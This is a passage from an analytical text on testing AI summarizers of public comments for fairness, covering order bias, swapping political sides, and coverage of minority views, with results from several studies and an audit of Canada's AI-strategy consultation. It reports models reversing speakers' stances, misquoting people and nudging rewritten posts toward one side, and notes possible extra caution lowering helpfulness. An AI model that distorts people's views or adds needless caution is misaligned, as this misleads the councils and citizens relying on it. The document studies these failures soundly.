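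Olabisi and Agrawal recommend shuffling. If a council shuffles the comments at random before every summary, the arrival order can't affect anyone's chances. The symmetry gap for order is then zero by construction, and the process satisfies anonymity with respect to order. Shuffling is easy, but it makes the result fair only in the sense that a lottery is fair, because the summary the council reads still depends on the draw. With six supporters and four opponents, for example, the first three places all go to the same side in one shuffle out of five.

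Averaging over several orders reduces this element of luck. With multiple-choice questions, a tester can average the model's probabilities for each answer over every order of the options. This removes all sensitivity to order, and in the experiments by Liusie and colleagues it usually raised accuracy too, for example from 61.2% to 68.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Llama on one dataset. But ten options have 3,628,800 possible orders. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) instead rotates the list so that each option takes each place once, which needs only n runs for n options.

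Rotation can miss part of the problem, because each comment keeps the same neighbours. In the curfew example, where a reason depends on the comment after it, every rotation of a file would produce the same summary. Testing a few dozen random orders would be a better check.

Averaging over rotations removes an advantage that depends on a group's position, but not one that a group keeps in every order. The tweet experiment illustrates both cases, because its three grouped orders were rotations of each other. For BART, the gap between groups in similarity scores is 0.15 to 0.23 in the separate orders, but about 0.04 when the scores are averaged over all three. For Claude 3 Opus, the gap stays at about 0.05 after averaging.

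Summaries are also harder to average than probabilities. A council could have the model write 30 summaries and count how many include each reason, but this would produce a table instead of a text. If the council then asks the model to merge the 30 summaries, their order could also affect the result.

Summarizing in stages changes the task instead. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, the models first summarized each speech separately under fixed headings, so no speech competed with another for space. In the simpler version they then combined these notes into a summary of the debate. In the longer version they first collected all the issues, all the positions, all the arguments and all the proposals, summarized each collection, and combined the results. These are the scores that the published coefficients predict for the first speaker, one halfway through and the last:

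| Model | One step | Speech notes, then summary | Speech notes, themes, then summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46, 0.17, 0.22 | 0.44, 0.20, 0.21 | 0.38, 0.26, 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35, 0.18, 0.20 | 0.34, 0.20, 0.19 | 0.26, 0.21, 0.20 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.47, 0.49, 0.45 | 0.44, 0.47, 0.41 |
| Phi-4 | 0.14, 0.08, 0.19 | 0.17, 0.08, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.15, 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09, 0.06, 0.11 | 0.12, 0.07, 0.28 | 0.10, 0.09, 0.09 |

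The longer version made the scores more even for the four models that had a clear order bias. For Claude Sonnet 4, the difference between the scores of the first speaker and one in the middle fell from 0.29 to 0.12, because the middle speaker's score rose and the first speaker's fell. The simpler version helped the Claude models much less and made order bias worse in Phi-4 and Gemma 3, which now strongly favoured the last speakers. A model that takes notes on each speech separately can still give more weight to the last notes in its input.

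Summarizing in stages also takes more requests to the model. A debate with 25 speeches needs 30 requests instead of one, for 25 sets of notes, four theme summaries and a final summary. Each step can lose or distort information, including connections between different people's points. According to *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, an earlier test in *On Context Utilization in Summarization with Large Language Models* (2023) found that stages helped with scientific papers but made summaries worse in every other field. The parliamentary version may have worked better because its headings matched what speeches contain.

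Reducing order bias can expose other biases. Phi-4's one-step summaries left out so many speakers that any difference between parties was undetectable. Once it summarized in stages, its summaries turned out to represent left-of-centre parties more faithfully than others.

### When order carries meaning

Shuffling is a fair test only if the statements don't depend on each other. Suppose a resident writes that a curfew would stop the vandalism at the bus shelter. A neighbour replies that a delivery van did the damage, and the resident answers, "Then I take that back." Shuffling might put the retraction before the claim, and the model could then reasonably report the vandalism as a current argument for the curfew. Parliamentary speakers also answer each other, so shuffling a debate could put a rebuttal before the speech it answers.

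A tester can often keep such replies together and shuffle only the separate conversations. Dates can matter too. If the council moved the curfew from ten o'clock to eleven halfway through the consultation, the meaning of a complaint about ten o'clock depends on when its author wrote it. The tester can add "reply to comment 12" or the submission date to the text of each comment, then shuffle the whole file. A good summarizer should still report the retraction and match each complaint to the right proposal.

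## Exchanging the two sides' positions

Of the four symmetry tests, mirroring comes closest to testing for what people usually mean by political bias, which is that a comment would have been treated differently if it had come from the other side. It is also the hardest to carry out because, unlike shuffling, it requires someone to understand each comment and choose a counterpart for it.

### Ten opinions in five mixes

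In *Fair or Framed?*, Yoo and Shin (2025) ran an experiment similar to the curfew example. They had seven language models write news articles from ten short opinions on a political topic. The 31 topics came from American politics and included gun control and the minimum wage. One, three, five, seven or nine of the ten opinions were left-wing and the rest were right-wing, so every mix had a mirror image. GPT-3.5 had rewritten the opinions as first-person interview statements, and each speaker had a name, such as Alex or Julia. The models wrote five articles for each set of statements, 10,850 in all.

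These were news stories, not summaries, and the instructions encouraged slant. They cast the model as a reporter "who does not strive for neutral coverage" and let it omit opinions that didn't suit its stance. The amount of slant is therefore weak evidence of how a summarizer would behave if a council told it to be fair. The direction is more informative, because the instructions didn't tell the model which side to favor.

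GPT-4o scored each article by adding up points for the headline, the conclusion and every person quoted, negative for left-wing content and positive for right-wing content. A total below zero made the article left-wing. Yoo and Shin then calculated

gap = P(left-wing article | left-wing minority) − P(right-wing article | right-wing minority)

If 30% of a model's articles favor the minority when it is left-wing, 30% should also favor the minority when it is right-wing. A difference between these two rates is a symmetry gap for mirroring.

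The table shows this gap and how often each model preferred the left-wing statement when Yoo and Shin asked it directly to choose between two opposing statements. It also shows how often an article quoted someone as holding the opposite of their real view, calculated from Yoo and Shin's published counts.

| Model | Preferred left-wing statement | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | Left-wing speakers reversed | Right-wing speakers reversed |
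|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 95% | 25.4 (18.1 to 32.6) | 23% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92% | 16.1 (9.9 to 22.6) | 35% | 42% |
| Mistral Small | 49% | 7.1 (2.0 to 12.2) | 31% | 36% |
| Mixtral | 73% | 6.3 (−0.9 to 13.4) | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 97% | 3.7 (−0.9 to 8.4) | 33% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93% | 2.5 (−1.9 to 6.8) | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | −0.8 (−5.8 to 4.3) | 32% | 34% |

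Only three models have a gap clearly above zero. Even for Mistral Small, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because each request produced five articles at once and those five probably resembled each other. Accounting for that resemblance would widen the intervals.

The models' answers to direct questions about their opinions poorly predicted whether they would treat the two minorities differently. GPT-4o almost always preferred the left-wing statement but treated the two minorities alike, while Mistral Small had no overall preference but treated them differently. Testers therefore still need to exchange the two sides' positions, even if they have asked a model for its opinions.

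Some of the lean might come from the prompt, which offered the model stances from strongly in favour of the topic to strongly against it, in that order. For many of the topics, including gun control and labour unions, being in favour is the left-wing position, so a model that tends to pick the first option would look left-wing. Reversing the order in half of the prompts would show whether this happened.

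Yoo and Shin also count it as evidence of bias that few articles were neutral. When the opinions were split five to five, only 11% of articles were neutral on average. But an article counted as neutral only if it scored exactly zero. The headline and the conclusion each added −2, 0 or 2 points, and every quoted person added or subtracted 1 or 3. An article that quoted an odd number of people therefore always had an odd score and could never be neutral, however balanced it was.

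All seven models failed a test that compared their articles with an even three-way split between left-wing, neutral and right-wing. But each mix appeared along with its mirror image, so a symmetric model should write as many left-wing articles as right-wing ones, with any number of neutral ones. GPT-4o wrote 766 left-wing and 733 right-wing articles, a difference well within chance, while the DeepSeek model wrote 963 and 540.

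### Quotations on the wrong side

Between 33% and 38% of the quotations in each model's articles reversed the speaker's stance. In one article, a speaker named Hannah supports left-wing policies, although her real statement was right-wing.

The prompt may have caused many of these reversals. It required direct quotations to be exact, but it also allowed the model to "rewrite statements to fit your stance". The scoring may also have added to the count, because GPT-4o had to assign every quotation to the left or the right, even those that had become vague. Two people agreed with nearly all of the scores they checked, but they checked only 150 articles, all about immigration and all from one model.

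A council can find a reversed quotation without a symmetry test by comparing it with the original comment. Mirroring also shows whether the errors hurt one side more. The DeepSeek model reversed the views of right-wing speakers about twice as often as those of left-wing speakers. GPT-4o reversed both at nearly the same rate, so it passes the symmetry test on this measure even though it misreports a third of the people it quotes.

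### Equal thirds as a target

*When Bigger Isn't Better* studies real summaries, though of news articles. It gave 13 models articles about the same event, including at least one each from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing publisher. It scored the summaries in several ways, two of which have conflicting targets.

Equal Fairness is a score based on a classifier that labels each sentence of the summary as left, centre or right. The score is the difference between the largest and smallest shares, so the ideal summary gives each leaning a third. Ratio Fairness instead measures how far the summary's mix of leanings departs from the mix in the source articles. If an event has six left-wing articles, one centrist and three right-wing, the ideal summary under Ratio Fairness is 60% left, 10% centre and 30% right, rather than a third each. A summary can meet both targets only if the sources are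 evenly split.

Both targets are neutral references of the kind symmetry tests are meant to avoid. Mirroring can't show which one to use, because a summarizer that always met one target would have no gap, whichever target it was.

The models in *When Bigger Isn't Better* consistently gave too little room to the centre and too much to the two partisan sides. Mirroring would not have detected this, because exchanging left and right leaves the centre where it was. A summarizer that ignored centrist articles in both files would show no gap between them. Testing for this bias would require exchanging the centre with one of the sides, and it's unclear what the centrist counterpart of an article against a tax rise would be.

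The labels also add uncertainty. Each article is given its publisher's rating, so a plain report from a left-wing newspaper counts as left-wing. The classifier also has no category for shared facts, so it has to label a sentence like "The court will rule on Tuesday" as left, centre or right. If it usually puts such sentences in one category, the summary will seem to favour that leaning.

### Rewriting one opinion at a time

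Models can also shift an opinion while tidying its wording. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine models rewrite short texts by people on 13 contested topics, with instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. On some topics the models polished social media posts, and on others they turned a one-sentence argument into a post. Classifiers then judged whether each text was for or against the topic.

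If a model treated both sides alike, it would reverse the same share of texts from each. These are the shares for two of the models:

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B: against became for | Gemma 3 12B: for became against | GPT-5.6 Luna: against became for | GPT-5.6 Luna: for became against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
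| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |

The classifiers labeled about 87% to 90% of human-written texts correctly, so some of these reversals are probably classification errors. But ordinary errors are very unlikely to produce 60.8% in one direction and 0.4% in the other.

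Most reversals went in the same direction as the model's nudges to texts that kept their stance. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded the reversals when measuring the nudges, so the agreement isn't circular. The models' own opinions don't fully explain the nudges. When asked for a statement on a topic, the models expressed opinions that matched the nudges only moderately (a correlation of 0.41). On atheism, they spoke favourably when asked directly but tended to nudge other people's posts against it.

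Tone might explain part of this pattern. Asking a model to make a post more polished or engaging encourages friendlier language, which usually sounds like support when the post is about feminism or a politician. For example, one post asked whether the country was so desperate that it would consider a woman over 60 as president, and a model turned it into praise for her experience. Tone could even explain the pattern for atheism, because many of the posts against it are warm statements of Christian faith. On this view, the two sides' posts were poor counterparts because one side's were insulting and the other's were encouraging.

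Political viewpoint also seems to matter. When Tsirtsis and colleagues added ideological viewpoints to the instructions, the nudges shifted as expected. For example, the nudge in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoints became more conservative.

The models rewrote single posts rather than summarizing them, but the results still matter to a council that summarizes comments in stages. If the step that condenses each comment turns opponents into supporters, the final summary will give the wrong majority even if the last step is fair.

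Tsirtsis and colleagues also traced an asymmetry to a single instruction. On the social network X, users can press a button to have Grok, a chatbot from xAI, explain a post. Using X's published prompt, the researchers had Grok explain 39 posts in favour of abortion rights and 39 against, and had another model classify the 1,170 claims in Grok's explanations. The claims supported the post's stance an estimated 24 percentage points more often when the post was against abortion rights. The prompt included a guideline to challenge mainstream narratives if necessary. Without that guideline, the asymmetry was no longer statistically significant.

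Some posts may have been easier to support with facts than their counterparts on the other side. But this can't explain the effect of the guideline, because the posts were the same with and without it. A tester can therefore learn something by comparing two prompts or two models on the same pairs, even if the pairs are imperfectly matched.

### Two scores for paired topics

Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, tested direct prompts instead of summaries. They wrote 50 pairs of topics that they consider opposites in American politics, such as socialism and capitalism, or Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan. They asked a model to write for and against each topic, using the same prompt wording for both topics in a pair.

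Phan and colleagues looked for covert bias, meaning differences in caveats, emphasis and scrutiny that are each defensible but together favour one side. For Sentiment Consistency, a judge model reads both answers in a pair together and grades the difference in their rhetoric as no bias, slight bias or frequent bias. For Helpfulness Consistency, a judge reads each answer alone and grades it as unhelpful, partially helpful or helpful. Phan and colleagues average the grades into percentages, where higher is better.

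| Model | Sentiment Consistency | Helpfulness Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after their training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |

GPT-5.5 graded the answers for these results, including its own. According to Phan and colleagues, other judges ranked the models in the same order.

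Two scores are needed because a model can do well on either one without being even-handed. A model that hedges every answer scores well on Sentiment Consistency because it treats both topics alike, but it scores badly on Helpfulness Consistency because it hasn't written what the user asked for. A summary of people's values that reports only "a range of views" fails the council in the same way. Phan and colleagues also tested a public system prompt that Anthropic wrote to make its Claude models even-handed. The prompt raised Sentiment Consistency but lowered Helpfulness Consistency by about as much, so part of the apparent gain in balance may have come from extra caution.

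Helpfulness Consistency is an average, though, and doesn't compare the two sides. If the three grades count as 0%, 50% and 100%, a model that helps fully with every left-wing topic and refuses every right-wing one scores 50%, and so does a model that helps halfway with everything. GPT-5.5's score of 76.3% is compatible with a difference of up to 47 points between the sides, with 100% on one and 52.6% on the other. For the trained model, which scored 95.1%, the difference can be at most 10 points. Phan and colleagues also ran a separate benchmark that checks whether a model treats paired requests alike. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on it, and their training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 82% to 98%.

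Sentiment Consistency has the opposite problem, because it seems to measure more than consistency. Phan and colleagues expect a low score for a model that enthusiastically argues whatever the prompt requests, because they consider each answer manipulative by itself. But if the model is equally one-sided for socialism and for capitalism, exchanging them should make no difference, so its symmetry gap is zero. A judge who gives it a low score is applying a standard for individual answers.

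The score is also unsigned, so a model that sometimes favours the left and sometimes the right could score as badly as one that always favours the left. Two answers on different subjects will differ somewhat even if the model is unbiased. Giving the judge some non-political pairs, such as answers about tea and coffee, would show how much of the shortfall comes from the difference in subject.

### A midpoint between two partisan texts

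Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts for each score. For the prompts about sentiment, another model first wrote two reference texts on the topic, one leaning left and one leaning right. A judge then placed each of Qwen's answers on a scale from 1 to 5, where 1 is far to the left, 5 is far to the right and 3 is the midpoint between the two texts. The reward was

reward = (closeness to the midpoint) × (helpfulness)

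Because the two parts are multiplied, a useless answer earns nothing even if it is perfectly balanced.

Demir and colleagues tried training on demographic pairs, which compares a model's answers to the two prompts in a pair. Here the judge instead compares each answer with a fixed midpoint built from two partisan texts, so this training does depend on a neutral reference.

The midpoint depends on how extreme the reference texts are. Suppose political lean could be measured from −10 on the left to 10 on the right. With reference texts at −6 and 6, the midpoint is 0. If the model that writes them produces a mild left-wing text at −2 and an extreme right-wing one at 6, the midpoint moves to 2, and training pushes answers to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would treat any such skewed midpoint as balanced. They checked texts from several models before choosing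 one, but they have not tried texts that people wrote and labelled.

They also note that the midpoint on an issue may not be the position most people would agree on, and suggest that developers might aim for the views of a representative citizens' assembly instead. In most cases, a midpoint would be the wrong way to summarize people's values. For example, if nine residents favour the curfew and one opposes it, a summary halfway between them would misinform the council.

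### Who decides what counts as a counterpart

All of these experiments depend on a choice of opposites. Phan and colleagues pair gun control with Second Amendment rights, but one is a type of policy and the other a constitutional protection. They also pair Obama with Reagan, and using George W. Bush instead might give a different result. In one pair of opinions from Yoo and Shin, the left-wing speaker says that every woman has the right to choose, and the right-wing speaker opposes abortion and supports strict legal limits. Only the right-wing speaker proposes a law, so an article about legislation would have reason to quote that speaker more.

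Suppose one resident writes, "A curfew would keep teenagers safe at night," and 80% of AI summaries include the point. The tester then replaces this comment with a matching one against the curfew and counts how many new summaries include its point.

| Counterpart | Summaries that include it | Gap in favour of the curfew |
|---|---|---|
| "A curfew would not keep teenagers safe at night." | 60% | 20 points |
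| "A curfew would punish teenagers who have done nothing wrong." | 80% | 0 points |
| "Families should decide when their children come home." | 90% | −10 points |

The same summarizer looks biased for the curfew in one row, unbiased in another and biased against it in the third. The bare denial is closest in wording to the claim about safety, but it is a weak argument because it gives no reason, so a good summarizer might include it less often. Opponents would be more likely to say the other two, but those appeal to fairness and family life, so they aren't the opposite of a claim about safety.

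Pairs are still worth using because some biases are hard to see without them. A caveat about one politician looks reasonable until the reader notices that a similar politician got none. Using many pairs also reduces the harm from imperfect ones, since errors mostly cancel in a signed average if some pairs make the left's case stronger and others the right's. When several models are tested on the same pairs, flaws in the pairs are unlikely to explain all of a large difference between the models, such as the one between GPT-4o and the DeepSeek model.

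But errors won't cancel if they all favor the same side. A person or model that understands one side better may write better arguments for it every time. Yoo and Shin warn that GPT-3.5, which rewrote their statements, may have introduced its own political biases.

A more basic objection is that opposing positions can deserve different treatment. Someone who says that the climate is warming has far better evidence than someone who calls it a hoax, and a model that describes both claims as equally credible misleads its readers. Phan and colleagues reply that their training affects only positions contested between left and right and leaves consensus positions alone. That still requires someone to decide which questions are contested.

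Their main example shows how a pair of requests can depend on one side's view of the dispute it is supposed to test. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it listed ten kinds of harm. When they asked it to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and criticized particular laws and movements instead. They see this as a double standard. Others might say that the two requests aren't equivalent in the United States, because harsh words about a religious minority carry more risk than harsh words about the majority religion. Those who believe that every religion should be equally open to criticism will accept the pair as a fair test, and those who give more weight to the risk will reject it, so the result can't settle their disagreement.

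The objection about evidence is weaker for a summary of residents' comments, because the council wants to know what people think, including people who are wrong. A summarizer can report that four residents believe something without endorsing it, and should do so as clearly as it reports what the other six believe. It may then add that the claim is false, which the tester should score separately from the report of who believes what.

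A tester can also have both sides choose the pairs. Supporters and opponents of the curfew could each write their best arguments and then say which of the other side's arguments are a fair match for their own. The tester would keep only the pairs that both sides accept. If several counterparts seem reasonable, the tester can run all of them to see how much the result depends on the choice. With the three counterparts in the table, the gap is somewhere between −10 and 20 points, which isn't good evidence of bias in either direction.

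Some questions have exact counterparts. Suppose residents disagree about whether to build a playground on North Street or South Street, and the two sites are invented and otherwise identical. Exchanging the street names throughout the file produces an exact mirror image, and the same exchange can mirror the summary. This test would reveal whether the model favours a majority or the option that comes first in the alphabet, but not whether it has a political lean, because the choice between two invented streets isn't political. Counterparts that match more closely usually have less political content.

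### When the sides are evenly split

Mirroring and order permutation can also conflict, even when the counterparts are perfect. Take a file with two anonymous comments, A for the curfew and B against it, that are exact counterparts. Mirroring turns A into B and B into A, so the file (A, B) becomes (B, A). That is the same two comments in a different order. The two tests therefore set two requirements for one file:

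- mirroring requires S(B, A) = T′S(A, B)
- order invariance requires S(B, A) = S(A, B)

Together they give

T′S(A, B) = S(A, B)

Exchanging the two sides' positions in the summary must leave it unchanged. This also applies to ten comments split five to five, as long as every comment has its counterpart in the file. If the comments carry names, the exchange also changes who holds which view, so the summarizer has to ignore names as well.

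The same argument explains ties in voting. If one person votes for an option and another votes against it, reversing both votes has the same effect as swapping them between the two people. Anonymity and neutrality then require the result f to equal −f, so f must be 0, a tie.

A text can also match its mirror image, but not if it presents the two sides one after the other, because it has to start with one of them. "Residents are evenly split on the curfew" stays the same when the sides trade places. The mirror image of "Five residents want the curfew for safety, and five oppose it as unfair" puts the opponents first, so the two texts differ. A summarizer that always produces the same text for the same set of comments therefore can't give each side's reasons in turn and satisfy both requirements exactly.

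A random choice of order solves the problem. S stands for a distribution of summaries, so the equation only requires each text to be as likely as its mirror image. Here is how three rules for choosing the first side perform:

| Rule | Satisfies order invariance | Satisfies mirroring |
|---|---|---|
| Always start with the supporters | Yes | No |
| Start with whoever commented first | No | Yes |
| Toss a coin | Yes | Yes |

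The conflict occurs only with even splits. If six residents are on one side and four on the other, a summarizer can satisfy both requirements by always starting with the majority.

Whether the order of mention matters depends on what the tester counts as substance. If the tester measures only each side's share of the words, a fixed order doesn't affect the result, and a summary with equal shares always passes. A council that publishes dozens of summaries a year might still not want every one to start with the supporters of its proposals.

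A bad summarizer can also pass if its output is random. Suppose a model responds to an even split by writing a wholly favourable summary half the time and a wholly hostile one the other half. Swapping favourable and hostile leaves the distribution unchanged, so the gap is zero, but every summary the council might read is one-sided. Similarly, for the even splits in Yoo and Shin's experiment, a model could satisfy mirroring by writing equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing articles without writing a balanced one.

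To catch this, the tester should compare each summary with its own mirror image before averaging:

slant = average of d( s, T′s ) over single summaries s

If slant is the difference in the supporters' share of the words between a summary and its mirror image, the model that switches between extremes has a slant of 100 points. Each of its summaries gives one side all the words, and the mirror image gives that side none. A model that always divides the words equally has a slant of zero, whichever side it mentions first. This check works only for evenly split files, since a summary of a six-to-four file shouldn't match its mirror image.

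A language model told to pick an order at random may still pick one order more often, so a council that wants a random order shouldn't rely on the model to choose it. The council can have the model write a separate paragraph for each side and use an ordinary program to randomize their order.

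## Leaving out minority and dissenting views

A summarizer that always writes "residents expressed a range of views" passes every symmetry test, but a council would soon notice that it is useless. The council would have more trouble noticing that a summarizer reports only the largest group's opinion, because its summaries would be specific and differ from one consultation to the next.

Suppose 100 residents comment on the curfew, 90 in favour and 10 against, and the summarizer writes only about the 90. The summary stays the same when the tester swaps names, shuffles the comments or rewords them. When the tester mirrors the file, so that 90 residents oppose the curfew and 10 favour it, the summary covers only the opponents, as symmetry requires. The tester therefore measures a gap of zero on every test, even though each summary leaves out ten people's views.

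As with the six-to-four file, mirroring doesn't determine how much space each side should get. The ten opponents could get 10% of the words, half of them, or none.

Coverage, the share of participants or distinct views that a summary represents, does tell these summarizers apart.

| Summary of the 100 comments | Participants covered | Views covered |
|---|---|---|
| "Residents expressed a range of views" | 0 of 100 | 0 of 2 |
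| Supporters' view only | 90 of 100 | 1 of 2 |
| Both views | 100 of 100 | 2 of 2 |

A tester who reported only the share of participants whose views were covered would give the second summary 90%, which sounds nearly complete. Reporting coverage separately for each group is more useful.

### Unusual opinions in DeliberationBank

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, first posted in October 2025, looked for this problem in summaries of real opinions. Its dataset, DeliberationBank, has 300 Americans' answers to each of ten questions. Half the questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the government should accept more refugees, and half were open, such as how AI had changed people's lives. The researchers had 18 models summarize between 10 and 300 answers at a time.

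The study's 4,500 raters judged 750 of these summaries, written by five models. One of their four scales was representativeness, or how far a summary reflected the opinion the rater had just written. The researchers used the ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small language model that takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and predicts the scores that person would give, from 0 to 1. They used it to score each summary against every opinion being summarized, which would have taken people far too long.

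DeliberationJudge agreed with people better than any general-purpose model the researchers tried, but its correlation with people's ratings of representativeness was only 0.47. On two new questions, the correlation fell to 0.20.

To find minority opinions, the researchers converted each answer into an embedding and calculated

isolation = average density around the answer's 20 nearest neighbours ÷ density around the answer itself

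A value above 1 means an answer has fewer similar answers around it than its neighbours do. The researchers counted the most isolated 10% as minority opinions. Across all ten questions, these answers scored 0.036 lower on representativeness than the rest, and the gap was similar for every model (0.031 to 0.040). When the researchers picked the same number of answers at random, the gap was 0.001.

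The minority gap was about 34 times the random one. That is good evidence that the gap isn't due to chance, but it doesn't mean that the gap is large. A random group's gap should be close to zero and would shrink further with more answers, so the ratio would rise even if the minority gap stayed the same. The raters' scale is a better guide to size. One point on their scale of 1 to 5 corresponds to 0.125 on the judge's scale, so the gap is about 0.3 of a point. Because the gap is an average, it could mean that the summaries dropped a few minority opinions entirely or represented many of them slightly less well.

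These minority opinions were also unusual individual answers rather than the smaller side of a dispute. On the tariff question, the researchers looked for isolated answers separately among people who expected good effects, bad effects and neither, so they found people with unusual reasons. One person welcomed tariffs for restarting conversations about race. On the AI question, another person used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a short summary of hundreds of answers can reasonably leave out. The researchers asked the models only for "an overall summary of the comments" and didn't mention rare views.

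The researchers also tried a second definition of a minority view. For each of two questions, one on tariffs and one on AI, they asked 1,000 new people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Those who said yes also scored lower, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. The groups picked out by the two definitions overlapped by less than 10%. Many of those who said their opinion differed had written something common, such as that they weren't sure what tariffs would do.

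Finding a gap under both definitions makes the result more convincing, but both gaps depend on DeliberationJudge's scores. DeliberationJudge may give unusual opinions low scores even when the summary mentions them, because its training data contained few like them. Its poor results on new questions make this plausible. People could check for this by taking a sample of the isolated answers and reading the summaries to see whether they mention them.

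*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* found no consistent trend by comment position, and its researchers concluded that position was not a major source of bias. Some descriptions of the study still say that comment order matters. An earlier abstract mentioned order bias as a risk of AI summarizers, and the introduction still lists it among the biases the study identified. Enríquez and colleagues cite the study as showing that summaries "exhibit sensitivity to input ordering". *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) cites only the weaker representation of minority voices, which the study's data support.

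### How Canada summarized 64,600 answers

In October 2025, Canada's innovation and industry ministry (ISED) asked the public 26 questions about a national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organizations sent over 64,600 answers. According to ISED's report, *Engagements on Canada’s Next AI Strategy* (2026), the ministry used four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to sort the answers into themes. Staff reviewed the results at several stages and aimed for at least 90% of the answers to be in the right category. They then drafted the report from the models' output, "with elements paraphrased or taken directly".

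Models and civil servants therefore produced the published summaries together, and an outsider can't tell which of them left something out. As the technology news site BetaKit noted in *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation*, ISED did not disclose its prompts or explain how it judged whether a classification was right. Without the prompts, nobody else can run the same process on a changed set of answers, which a symmetry test requires. But outsiders can still measure coverage, because that requires only the answers and the finished summary, and ISED published both.

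Mahajan (2026), in *Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation*, used them to audit two of the report's eight topics: education and skills, and safe AI and public trust. The audit covers 5,253 texts, each combining one person's answers on one topic. Since 2,392 people wrote on both topics, the texts come from 2,861 people. The official summary of each topic is six sentences long. For person i, with eᵢ as the embedding of their text and sⱼ as the embedding of sentence j,

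coverage of i = largest of cos(eᵢ, s₁), …, cos(eᵢ, s₆)

A person's coverage is the cosine similarity between their text and the closest sentence in the summary. The cosine is close to 1 when two texts have similar meanings.

Mahajan compared the official summaries with a deliberately crude alternative that used the texts of six randomly chosen participants as the summary.

| | Education and skills | Safe AI and public trust |
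|---|---|---|
| Average coverage, official summary | 0.514 | 0.533 |
| Average coverage, six random texts (2,000 draws) | 0.565 | 0.579 |
| Difference | −9.1% | −8.0% |
| Standard deviation between random draws | 0.024 | 0.022 |

The finding that six random people would represent the public better than the official summary is less damning than it seems, because the comparison favours the random texts. They are written in the same style as the texts they are compared with, and each can answer up to three questions, while a summary sentence usually makes one point. "Public infrastructure must ensure equitable access to these opportunities" will resemble few people's answers, even if many of them want equal access. Mahajan's methods include a style-adjusted version of the official summary, which would help to separate style from content, but the main results include no figures for it.

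The evidence that the official summaries did worse than chance is also weaker than Mahajan reports. Both are about two standard deviations below the average random draw. If the draws follow a bell curve, roughly one in fifty would do as badly, which doesn't fit the reported p < 0.001. Mahajan also measured how far the overall distribution of participants' texts was from that of the summary sentences. On that measure, the official summaries were only 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations worse than the average draw, so many random draws did worse.

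In a further analysis, about 77% and 83% of the key phrases in the two summaries also appeared in participants' texts, but only 13% and 18% of the participants' key phrases appeared in the summaries. Mahajan considers this imbalance inconsistent with good-faith compression. But a fair summary would show the same imbalance, because any six-sentence summary of more than 2,000 texts has to leave out most of their phrases, and a faithful one will take most of its own phrases from them.

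### Who had the lowest coverage

Mahajan classifies 16.9% of participants on education and 15.3% on trust as effectively excluded, meaning their coverage is more than one standard deviation below the average. On a bell curve, about 16% of people always fall that far below the average, so these percentages barely measure the quality of the summaries. If a better summary raised everybody's coverage by 0.2, the same people would still count as excluded.

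It is more informative to see who they were. Mahajan grouped similar texts with a clustering algorithm and had a language model name each cluster after reading ten typical texts. These are eight of the 16 clusters:

| Topic | Cluster | Texts | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | Critique of educational technology | 173 | 78.6% |
| Education | Opposition to AI in society | 387 | 40.3% |
| Education | Scepticism towards AI in education | 304 | 0.7% |
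| Education | Workforce skills | 335 | 0.0% |
| Trust | Distrust in technology and oversight | 193 | 88.1% |
| Trust | Trust through transparency and regulation | 251 | 50.2% |
| Trust | Rejection of AI | 321 | 33.0% |
| Trust | Building public trust in AI | 503 | 0.0% |

Critics of AI had much lower coverage overall, and the same clusters had the lowest coverage when Mahajan repeated the analysis with two other embedding models. Cluster size doesn't explain the gap, since the cluster opposed to AI was larger than the one about workforce skills. So the Canadian summaries don't seem to simply follow the majority, and a mirrored file might have revealed a difference in how the summarizer treated the two sides.

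But the pattern has exceptions. Almost nobody in the sceptical education cluster counted as excluded, and the published totals imply that at most about 10 of the 415 sceptics on trust did. Half of the people in the transparency and regulation cluster counted as excluded, although the trust summary opens with the claim that trust "hinges on transparency, accountability and robust governance". For many of that cluster's texts, either the cluster's name or the exclusion score is a poor fit.

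Embedding similarity can understate or overstate how well a summary covers a person's view. In Mahajan's example, a person writes that AI will destroy the teaching profession. A summary that mentions "concerns about job displacement" includes that worry in a general form but may still score low, so Mahajan treats low coverage as a reason to investigate, not as proof of exclusion. Conversely, a text against AI in schools could score high because it matches the official sentence that recommends teaching AI from kindergarten onwards, and its author would count as covered by a sentence they reject.

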